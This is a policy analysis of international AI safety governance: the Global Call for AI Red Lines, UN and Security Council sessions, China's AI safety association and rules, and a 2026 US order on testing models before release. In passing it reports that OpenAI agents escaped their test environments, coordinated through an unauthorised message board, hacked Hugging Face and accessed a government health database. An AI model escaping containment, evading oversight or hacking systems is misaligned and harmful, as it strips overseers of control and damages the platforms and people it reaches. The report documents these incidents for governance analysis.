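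The fear that AI could help people build weapons has changed companies' behavior much more than the fear of AI replication. Because of the weapons risk, companies, mostly in the United States, have delayed features, restricted customers and paid for expensive trials. Meanwhile, the leading American companies relaxed their thresholds for replication. None of this required an agreement with China, and the scientists' statement probably had little to do with it.

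## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the United Nations

The scientists who drew up the Beijing red lines took them to officials in private. In September 2025, several of them joined a public appeal to all governments, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which its organisers launched during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly. The *Global Call* urged governments to agree on international red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, they have not done so. China supports UN talks on AI, while the United States opposes any global system of control.

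### Organisers and signatories

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The director of the research centre that Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley helped to organise it. More than 200 people and 50 organisations signed at the start, and more than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed. The signatories include 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, 11 former heads of state and ministers, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's chief information security officer.

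The campaign does not break down its totals by country, but at least four individuals and four organisations among the signatories are Chinese. Zhipu's signature, under its new name Z.ai, is more interesting than those of Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, who had all signed IDAIS statements before. Zhipu signed as a company, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic staff signed as individuals. Taiwan's cyber ambassador also signed, which would make it awkward for Beijing to endorse the text officially.

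### Ten examples

The organisers did not endorse any particular red line, and left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. They offered ten examples instead:

- **Limits on use:** nobody should give AI control of nuclear launches, deploy weapons that kill without meaningful human control, use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, pass an AI system off as a human, use AI to abuse or secretly manipulate children, or use superhuman persuasion on whole populations.
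- **Limits on AI systems:** nobody should release uncontrolled hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, deploy systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, or build systems that can replicate without human authorisation or that humans cannot shut down.

Washington and Beijing could easily accept some of the proposed red lines, and had already affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. Others would be much harder to accept, because both armed forces want autonomous weapons and China's police rely heavily on surveillance. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, but mass surveillance continued.

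A list this broad is hard to turn into a single agreement. In the earlier calculation, a government that must accept the whole list compares the total of *pL* + *H* with the total of *G*, so one item that requires a large sacrifice can outweigh nine that require small ones. The campaign avoids this problem by endorsing none of its examples, but that lets a government praise the Call without accepting any limit.

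The organisers' plan was also more modest than their demand. They hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or willing governments would issue a joint statement opening talks on a treaty. Neither outcome would have put an enforceable red line in place by the deadline.

### How matters stand at the deadline

The campaign says it has been in contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops in six months. Representatives came from Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and elsewhere, but the campaign mentions no American or Chinese officials. According to the organisers, the same six dangers, including weapons, hacking and loss of control, came up at every workshop. This consistency is encouraging, although people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them.

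Some of the campaign's other claims are careless. It lists Vice President Vance among leaders who have supported binding international guardrails since the launch, which is hard to reconcile with his government's statements. It also lists Pope Francis, who died five months before the launch.

The organisers had hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at an AI summit in India in February 2026. They held a workshop there but report no endorsement. They also wanted the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July, to define red lines in an outcome document. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), of the more than 1,500 submissions to the Dialogue, most of those from non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments put building up their own AI capacity first.

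Two UN meetings in November went no better. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Days later, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft about the UN's role in discussing civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. The United States objected, as did the European Union, Britain and Japan. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. This disagreement over who should discuss civilian AI suggests that governments are far from agreeing on what to forbid.

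UN Secretary-General António Guterres has in effect set a new deadline. In late November, he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### The scientific panel

Scientists now have an official role at the UN. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and Yoshua Bengio co-chairs it. On the scale used here, the panel is an institution. The Global Call did not lead to its creation, because the Assembly set up the panel shortly before the campaign began.

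The organisers suggested that the panel publish a brief on red lines that inspectors could verify. In September 2026 the panel published a brief on AI agents and the loss of human control. It was prompted by an incident that July in which agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. According to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), the brief warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm.

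### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

Two days after the date on the panel's brief, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, explains France's case for bringing the subject to a body that deals with war and peace. France argued that AI makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry available to more people, some of whom will use it to do harm.

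*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed going in stages. Countries would start with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system.

States would give up almost nothing in the first stage, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons. The second stage is much harder, but without verification, states could break an AI ban as easily as the Soviet Union broke the convention. The first stage is therefore worth having mainly if it leads to the second.

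Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. This requires less of governments than Amodei's plan, since a country can report an accident without giving up any system. Altman also said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

Bengio, speaking as the panel's co-chair, told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that he also called for governments to license frontier AI. Licensing would be binding, so he was asking for more than either executive proposed as a first step.

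Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling AI. When his staff tried to use closed American models against OpenAI's runaway agents, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. Roytburg points out that only a few rich companies could easily meet the testing requirements that Amodei and Altman favoured. Amodei and Altman's commercial interest is a reason to examine their proposals closely, but it does not reduce the danger.

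The executives seem to have impressed at least one government more than the scientists did. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said the technology leaders were right to admit that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) also reports his promise to put AI safety at the centre of the G20, the group of large economies, when Britain leads it in 2027. Bengio had been giving similar warnings since 2023, but governments may listen more closely when the people selling a product call it dangerous.

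### The American answer

President Trump had replied the day before the session, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who fear AI to those who warn about climate change. His government would watch AI through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

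At the Council, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. He had already told the Council in the week the Global Call began that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that a State Department official proposed partnerships among free-market economies instead in June 2026.

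### The Chinese answer

On 24 September, as he prepared to receive President Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But the day before, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, had called for a global governance framework with the UN as the main channel and for countries to work together on emergency response, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Fu also wanted humans to keep the final decision over military AI.

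China has reasons to prefer the UN that have little to do with safety. Developing countries have most of the votes there, and many of them share China's dislike of American technology controls. Fu criticised "exclusive small circles" that force countries to take sides, and said AI should not be a game for the rich. Xinhua's account of his speech mentions no limit on the models that Chinese companies may build.

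Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain "under human control". Roytburg thinks this echoes Bengio's reference, at the Security Council session, to AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". The phrase is poor evidence that Bengio influenced Xi, because a Chinese government committee had used almost the same words in 2021.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

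China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. The members reportedly include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. WAICO's stated purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres with Southeast Asian and African countries.

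Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference where Xi promoted WAICO, describes two views of the organisation. One is that China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN can produce anything binding. The other is that WAICO complements the UN, since Guterres has proposed a fund with much the same aims. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions, but that in practice WAICO will complement the UN.

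Either way, WAICO does not seem to be mainly a safety body. Training places and cooperation centres may be valuable, but they do not limit frontier AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If WAICO's members share this view, it would probably resist strict red lines.

Some evidence points the other way. A leading AI safety researcher joked in Shanghai that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Several people Graylin met there also volunteered support for an international standard for safety tests modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency. But he found that Chinese regulators worry mainly about controlling information. He expects proposals about losing control of AI to make little progress in China, and thinks proposals about criminals and terrorists, which include Amodei's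 first step, have a better chance.

### Political cover or an easy target

Supporters of a broad appeal can argue that it gives leaders political cover. A president who limits a valuable technology risks looking weak, but may find the decision easier if Nobel laureates, former presidents and company insiders have all called for limits. A government that refuses may also be isolated and blamed. If Johnston is right, fear of such blame helped persuade China to sign the nuclear test ban in 1996.

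Leaders are talking about AI more, but they would probably have discussed it at length without the Global Call. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022. The Hugging Face attack had given leaders much to discuss, and on the day of the Council session, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database.

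The current US government also does not seem much troubled by isolation. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts Trump's position even with Xi's. Yet at the same committee meeting that held the November vote on AI, the United States was one of three countries to oppose a trade resolution that 134 supported.

The opposing argument is that going through the UN makes American agreement less likely. In the same week that Trump denounced a "globalist scheme", his Treasury secretary said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. This resembles the alert system Amodei requested from the Council. The administration was evidently willing to discuss with Beijing what it would not accept from the UN. The UN also lets other countries attach their own aims to a safety proposal, and any American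 president would find it hard to support an AI text introduced by Russia.

This is a good argument against relying on the UN, but it does not show that the campaign did any harm. Kratsios rejected global governance so soon after the launch that he was probably stating existing policy. The proposal to China went ahead despite a year of campaigning. The Global Call probably made little difference in Washington either way.

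The organisers could still seek a treaty without the United States. They cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which smaller powers and campaigners achieved although the largest military powers refused to join. Clearing its own mines makes a country's people safer whatever other countries do, but banning dangerous AI protects them less, because a model built in California or Hangzhou can harm people anywhere. Members of an AI treaty would need some way to pressure outsiders, such as barring companies from selling models that cross the red lines, much as the Beijing signatories proposed in 2024.

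## China's AI safety association and the wider record of Chinese policy

China asks the UN for global rules on AI, but its speeches there place no obligations on Chinese companies, so its domestic policy is a better guide to how seriously its leaders take the dangers. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Several scientists from the dialogues helped to create it. China has also produced company pledges, plans, standards and laws on AI safety. So far the rules that companies must follow deal mainly with content, and catastrophic risks appear only in non-binding texts.

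### From Bletchley to Paris

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs the association's origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. A few Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risks since the late 2010s. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes, which gave these scientists a specific kind of institution to ask for.

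Singer and colleagues single out four people who helped build a Chinese equivalent. All four could get a hearing from officials without IDAIS. Andrew Yao brought scientific prestige. He returned from the United States in 2004 and created an elite computer science class at Tsinghua whose graduates have started leading AI companies, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. Xue Lan advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former diplomat, led the drafting of a set of AI principles in 2019. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee on AI governance, served on a UN advisory body and runs a safety institute for the city of Beijing.

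The launch still came 15 months after Bletchley. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute after Max Tegmark raised it. Institutions in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In September Zeng showed an audience at the UN a slide naming a new research network, but months passed without an official announcement.

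The association finally appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes the Chinese government delegation there, led by a vice premier, as low-key. The government let the main contenders share the title instead of choosing one. The eight founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The most surprising member is an industrial development centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, because the centre had done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent industry's interests. "Safety" comes before "development" in the association's English name but after it in the Chinese name.

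Chinese officials had their own reason to support CnAISDA. Other countries' AI safety institutes had formed a network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described CnAISDA as a way for China to "take a seat at the table". By the Paris summit, ten jurisdictions had launched institutes of some kind. China would probably have launched one too, even if IDAIS had never met.

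The scientists' influence is easier to see in the risks the association chose to address. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI, but CnAISDA wrote about "catastrophic or existential risks" in its founding text. A Chinese institute set up by diplomats alone might well have left out such risks.

### What the founding text asked for

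Much of the text is typical of Chinese diplomatic papers. It puts the UN at the centre of AI governance and asks leading countries to help developing ones. But it also calls on scientists and governments to reach a consensus on "risks and red lines", and to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may endanger humanity. The introduction mentions the consensuses that scientists have already formed, probably including the IDAIS statements.

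The Chinese version calls for early warning of such systems but does not mention thresholds. This makes it less demanding, because a warning does not oblige anyone to act or give regulators a point at which to do so.

Another passage says countries should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. That is hard to reconcile with Fu Ying's defence of open models at the same summit.

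The founding text passes the wording test more clearly than any other Chinese document discussed here. However, Yao, Xue and Fu had all signed IDAIS statements before they helped create the association, so the similar wording shows that they took their own ideas into a new institution. Officials may have approved the text without attaching much importance to it, and their approval doesn't show that the three had persuaded them.

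### What the association has done since

In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it did not test models. Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. By autumn an official of China's main economic planning agency had confirmed that the government backed the association, but AI Frontiers found that it still had no dedicated staff or budget.

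The association has mostly held meetings. In July 2025 it hosted panels at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, including some on how countries could verify each other's claims about AI. A year later it brought more than 70 people to a closed-door discussion of frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to the Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, India and elsewhere attended. Yao described the dangers of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's own thinking. Speakers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented ways to test models and to grade how mature a developer's safety work is.

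All of that technical work came from member institutions, which would presumably have done it anyway. One topic that evening was the proper role of AI safety research institutions, so the members may still be debating what CnAISDA is for. It counts as an institution on the scale used here, though one with little substance. Its main value is probably that foreigners know whom to contact. That is less useful to Americans, because in March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of AI, a founding member, on a trade blacklist. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it is likely to make American researchers nervous.

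### "Always under human control"

One phrase spread from a Chinese expert committee to the White House. Its history is a useful test of influence because we know when most of the steps happened.

Chinese leaders had long said that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan explains that, in context, they seem to have meant that China should control its own technology. The phrase Xue Lan's committee chose in 2021 was much closer to what AI safety researchers worry about, but it was only one of six nonbinding ethical norms from a single ministry.

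In July 2023 Zeng Yi warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. At the same meeting, China's ambassador called for people to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the committee's phrase on 20 October, before the first IDAIS statement at the end of the month.

Xi used the phrase again in his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference. On 24 September he told President Trump at the White House that the two countries should "maintain human control over AI technologies", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). China's account also included proposals for continued dialogue and joint work against misuse, according to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026).

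The dialogues came too late to have introduced the phrase, but Chinese scientists may have taken it to Xi. Xue could have done so, since he chaired the 2021 committee and advises the State Council, but no public document shows that he or anyone else did. An official could also have derived the phrase from the party's familiar term "controllable". It is easy for a leader to adopt because no government favours losing control, and because Xi did not have to say which systems would fail the test.

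The words around the phrase are more informative because they refer to a more specific idea. In July 2026 Xi also said that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as MIRI records. Loss of control was the main subject of the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai a year earlier. But by the time Xi spoke, news stories about AI systems going rogue had been appearing for months, so his advisers did not need a scientists' statement to hear of the danger.

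A second phrase followed a similar sequence, which can easily mislead because the ideas seem to move from scientists to the top of the government in seven months. In September 2024, the IDAIS scientists in Venice called for emergency preparedness. In February 2025, CnAISDA asked for early warning thresholds. In April 2025, the Politburo called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", and the State Council's AI Plus plan used almost the same list later that year, according to an August 2026 article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper. Xi repeated the list in his 2026 speech.

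But the party already used this vocabulary for other hazards. In July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting, its leaders called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" in biosafety, in the same passage where they called for oversight of AI. Officials could have taken these terms from their own manuals on epidemics and floods. Scientists may still have helped persuade them to classify AI with those disasters.

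### Laws, pledges and plans

The table sets out the main domestic measures. "Catastrophic risk" here means dangers such as loss of control, mass-casualty weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

| Date | Measure | Binding on companies? | Covers catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes | Yes | No, mainly content |
| July 2023 | Rules on generative AI | Yes | Barely, mainly political content |
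| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | No, an instruction to officials | Probably, but vaguely |
| 2024, 2025 and 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0 | No, guidance | Yes |
| December 2024 | Safety commitments by 17 companies | No, voluntary | Yes |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | No, a signal to officials | Probably, but vaguely |
| Late 2025 | AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | Part of a binding law, but general | Not specifically |
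| 2026 | Proposed national standards on AI safety | Not by themselves | Some may |

#### The Third Plenum and the company commitments

At the Third Plenum in July 2024, the party's leaders set economic and social policy for the next five years and called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The short clause is ambiguous because *anquan* means both safety and security. Sheehan concludes from its place in the document that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The clause comes in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosafety, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content.

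The follow-up texts were less clear. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A People's Daily article by a senior official in Jiangsu province came closer to the scientists' concerns by calling for research on "frontier safety technology".

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. The commitments closely follow those from the Seoul summit that May, which only one Chinese company had signed at the time. This is good evidence that ideas from abroad can change Chinese wording, but these ideas came from a summit organised by governments rather than a dialogue among scientists. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese version succeeded because it fitted China's interests and institutions.

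The pledges may also be easy to leave. When CnAISDA reissued them in a slightly stronger form in July 2025, DeepSeek did not sign, and nobody appears to have penalised the company.

#### The Politburo and the safety framework

The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025, and the readout warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues see the leadership's increasingly concrete language about managing AI risks as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA may be having an influence. But the session came three months after DeepSeek released a model that put Chinese AI close to the world's best. That release is a more obvious reason for the session than the work of CnAISDA, which had no budget.

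The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, highlighted version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework for its guidance on sorting risks and responding to them at each stage of an AI system's life, according to China Daily. By September 2026 the standards body had produced version 3.0. In July, Graylin had found regulators preoccupied with information control, but in September China's AI regulator raised the dangers of loss of control and of AI in biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026). The change may be real, but in the meantime OpenAI's runaway agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Xi was about to discuss AI with Trump.

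#### Laws and standards

China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in late 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The clause states general policy and does not require developers to pass a safety test. China's most detailed binding rules on chatbots still date from 2023. Even these became milder between the draft and the final version, which gave equal weight to development and safety.

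Most of the detailed work now happens in standards. The main standards body set up a working group on AI safety in early 2026. In May the group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 350 people, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). A standard can become compulsory in practice if a regulator uses it to decide which products to allow. This is a likely way for Chinese scientists' ideas to become binding on companies, if they ever do, and institutions such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have the technical knowledge to contribute to the standards.

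CAICT has added frontier risks to its own safety tests. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies register to have their models assessed and receive a certificate. A company with a worrying model can therefore avoid the tests by not registering.

Officials move faster when they can see a problem. OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in early 2026, quickly prompted warnings from several government agencies, dedicated standards, and safety checks on cloud platforms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Officials could already see that people were giving software control of their computers, so they did not need an international statement to alert them.

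There is little sign yet of changed conduct. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. The release is relevant because Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines. But a company may release a model in stages to limit harm or because it is short of computing power, so the release alone is weak evidence of a change.

#### Who could enforce a limit

Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, argues that China is building a network for AI safety, so foreigners who ask where its AI safety institute is have been asking the wrong question. Shanghai develops much of the testing infrastructure, while Beijing institutions define the risks. He thinks the network is becoming a serious partner for other countries.

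He also identifies its main weakness. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably China's most capable tester, but there is little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release, or that a bad result would affect whether regulators approve the model. The laboratory also develops models, so it would be judging its competitors.

Responsibility for AI policy is also unclear within the government. Asia Society lists at least eight bodies with a role, including the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the security services and the army. Scientists who convince one of them may still have to wait for the others to agree.

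### Persuasion, growth and standing abroad

The case that scientists influenced the leadership rests mostly on timing. In late 2025, Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #24* that experts, rather than political leaders, were behind most of the talk of frontier risks at the World Internet Conference, a gathering with close ties to the internet regulator. The official accounts of the main sessions did not address AI safety. Eight months later, Xi himself warned about loss of control, a reference Triolo calls "groundbreaking". One would expect this sequence if an epistemic community had gradually persuaded the government.

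A more sceptical view is that Beijing uses AI safety to improve its standing abroad. Singer and colleagues believe the scientists' fears are genuine, but think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. CnAISDA has an English-only website and launched in Paris, so it certainly looks designed for foreigners. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) reports that 16 Chinese scientific associations issued their own call for global AI governance in April 2026, partly to help build a "global academic consensus". Their call is so similar to the government's position that it is hard to tell whether the associations were influencing the government or the government was influencing them.

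A desire for standing abroad does not fully explain China's attention to AI safety, since few foreigners read the public safety section of a Third Plenum decision or attend standards committee meetings. The party also has a domestic reason to care, because an AI system that shut down hospitals or power stations would threaten public order and the party's authority. In the earlier calculation, China would suffer the harm *H* whatever other countries did. Leaders already know that such an accident would be bad, but scientists can convince them that it is possible.

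Chinese leaders usually put growth first. Their policy advisers often repeat a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when China seemed to be behind and its economy was weak, leaders prioritized growth. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a new confidence after DeepSeek's success, along with promises to create and improve AI laws. On this account, Chinese leaders talk more about safety when they feel less far behind. This explanation fits the dates of the 2023 rules and the 2025 Politburo session at least as well as the timetable of the dialogues does.

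But Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that Chinese AI companies grew rapidly after Beijing had regulated them. This weakens the argument that China could not adopt binding safety rules without sacrificing growth. The existing rules may have been easy to follow, however, since companies can filter political content without giving up a model's most valuable abilities. Limiting a model's hacking or biology abilities could hold companies back much more.

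Not all Chinese scientists want such limits. In 2021 Wen Gao co-wrote a paper arguing that, without enough countermeasures, an AI system that rapidly improved itself would lead to catastrophe. But Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions based on "one concern or another". He takes the danger seriously in theory but wants regulators to make systems trustworthy rather than hold them back. Gao sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, so leaders who prefer growth can also be following expert advice.

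The debate over slowing AI development shows how the source of an idea affects its reception. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slower development. The Chinese government did not respond publicly. In September, Dario Amodei published a longer proposal that also called for tighter limits on selling chips to China. China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", and Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War script".

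Sheehan and Zhuang argue in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) that these attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei had described China, not about the idea of a slowdown. They found scepticism rather than outright rejection among Chinese technologists and policy experts, many of whom doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable. Some influential experts privately told them that they were interested in slowing down. Private remarks to American researchers are weak evidence of what the government will do, but they suggest that Chinese scientists who raised the idea at home would be more likely to be heard than an American executive who also wants to cut off China's chips.

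The next model releases will test China's leaders more than another speech would. In June 2026 a co-founder of Zhipu predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers whether Beijing would license such a model, lock it down or let the company release it. Chinese companies often let anyone download their best models. If regulators blocked such a release because criminals might misuse the model, that would be China's first clear case of a binding limit aimed at catastrophic risk. Researchers could then investigate how regulators made the decision and which scientists they consulted.

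## The US order of June 2026 and the wider record of American policy

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets AI companies give the government their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. This was a large change for an administration that had mocked worries about AI safety a year earlier. Officials acted because the AI model Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and there is no sign that a statement by Chinese and Western scientists influenced them.

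### The record before 2026

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. He signed it a day before the first IDAIS statement appeared, so the dialogues cannot have influenced it. Individual scientists may have influenced it, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had testified to a Senate subcommittee that July.

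Trump repealed the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. Three weeks later Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The centre's new name left out "safety", but it kept testing models with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 the government also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The institute that the US had announced at the Bletchley summit therefore survived after the policy behind it ended, and officials could build on its work when they began to worry about AI again.

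### Mythos and the 90-day draft

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking abilities. Within days the Federal Reserve and the Treasury summoned the heads of America's biggest banks to discuss the danger, according to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic CEO Meets White House Over Mythos AI*. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. The government was then fighting Anthropic in court because the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Officials must have taken the model seriously to meet Amodei during that dispute.

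Several agencies then spent weeks negotiating an executive order. The draft invited companies to submit their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support, according to Fortune (2026). Technology companies pushed to cut the period to 14 days, The Standard reported.

The idea came from the United States. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the draft as an extension of CAISI's agreements with companies. Frazier had proposed a similar testing period with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser.

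### The cancelled signing

The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May and called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary testing would become a licensing system and let China overtake the United States. Another source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

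The lead over China was probably not the whole reason. Twelve days later Trump signed much the same text, with 30 days in place of 90. The lead had hardly changed by then, but the politics had. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the proposal. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, and Trump decided that 30 days had enough support from industry.

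### What the order does

The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
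3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The order also rules out any reading that would create compulsory licensing.

Only one of the five Beijing red lines, the one on cyberattacks, relates to these tests. The order does not mention AI systems that copy themselves, deceive their developers or help people build biological weapons. It also does not forbid anything, because a company can release a model whatever its score.

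The order is much closer to the London statement, which the IDAIS scientists had signed less than two months earlier. Both tie testing before release to a model's hacking ability and provide for trusted defenders to get early access.

The scientists may not deserve credit for the order. Anthropic had already tested Mythos for hacking ability and restricted its release, so the scientists and the officials could both have been following the company's example. The White House also refused the "legal compact" that the scientists wanted instead of purely voluntary promises. The 90-day draft and the final order differ mainly in the number of days, and it was companies that argued about that.

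### Who had access

| Person or group | Contact with the White House | Position on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Met Wiles and Bessent on 17 April | In favour |
| OpenAI | Briefed on the draft | In favour |
| David Sacks | Phoned Trump on 21 May and dialled in to the deciding meeting on 1 June | Against the 90-day version |
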